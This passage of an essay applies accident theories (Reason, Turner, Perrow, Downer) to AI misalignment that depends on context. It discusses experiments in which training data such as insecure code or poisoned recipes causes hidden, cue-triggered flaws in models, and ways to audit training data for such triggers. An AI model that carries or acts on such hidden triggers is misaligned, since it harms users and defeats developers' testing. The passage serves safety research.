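The idea fits future accidents less well, because people now know about the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe cases of context-dependent misalignment is low, but lists among its limitations that some may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. If such a flaw caused an accident at an AI company next year, the company could say it had not known about that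 trigger, but it could hardly say that nobody had questioned whether ordinary tests would reveal the flaw. Turner's or Reason's theory would then probably explain the accident better than Downer's.

A stronger reason not to treat these flaws as unknowable is that researchers can experiment on them. Dubiński and colleagues could train a model on secure code instead of insecure code, keep the questions the same, and repeat the training several times. Nobody can rerun the voyage of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* with a looser timetable to see whether the crew shuts the doors. The researchers also see the models that do not fail, which gives them the comparison Perrow found missing from accident inquiries. An experiment can refute a claim that a particular set of examples causes a particular flaw, whereas Reason conceded that no experiment could refute his model of accidents.

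These experiments are easier than a developer's real task because the researchers knew what they had put into the training data and could choose cues to match. Dubiński's team thinks a developer without this knowledge is unlikely to guess the cues. Inspecting the training data as well as the finished model would therefore help. Murray and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, a model whose developers had published all its training data, and often traced strange behaviour to a simple pattern that nobody had noticed. Such patterns can suggest which cues to test. For example, a developer who finds a batch of poisoned fish recipes in the data would know to ask the model about fishing.
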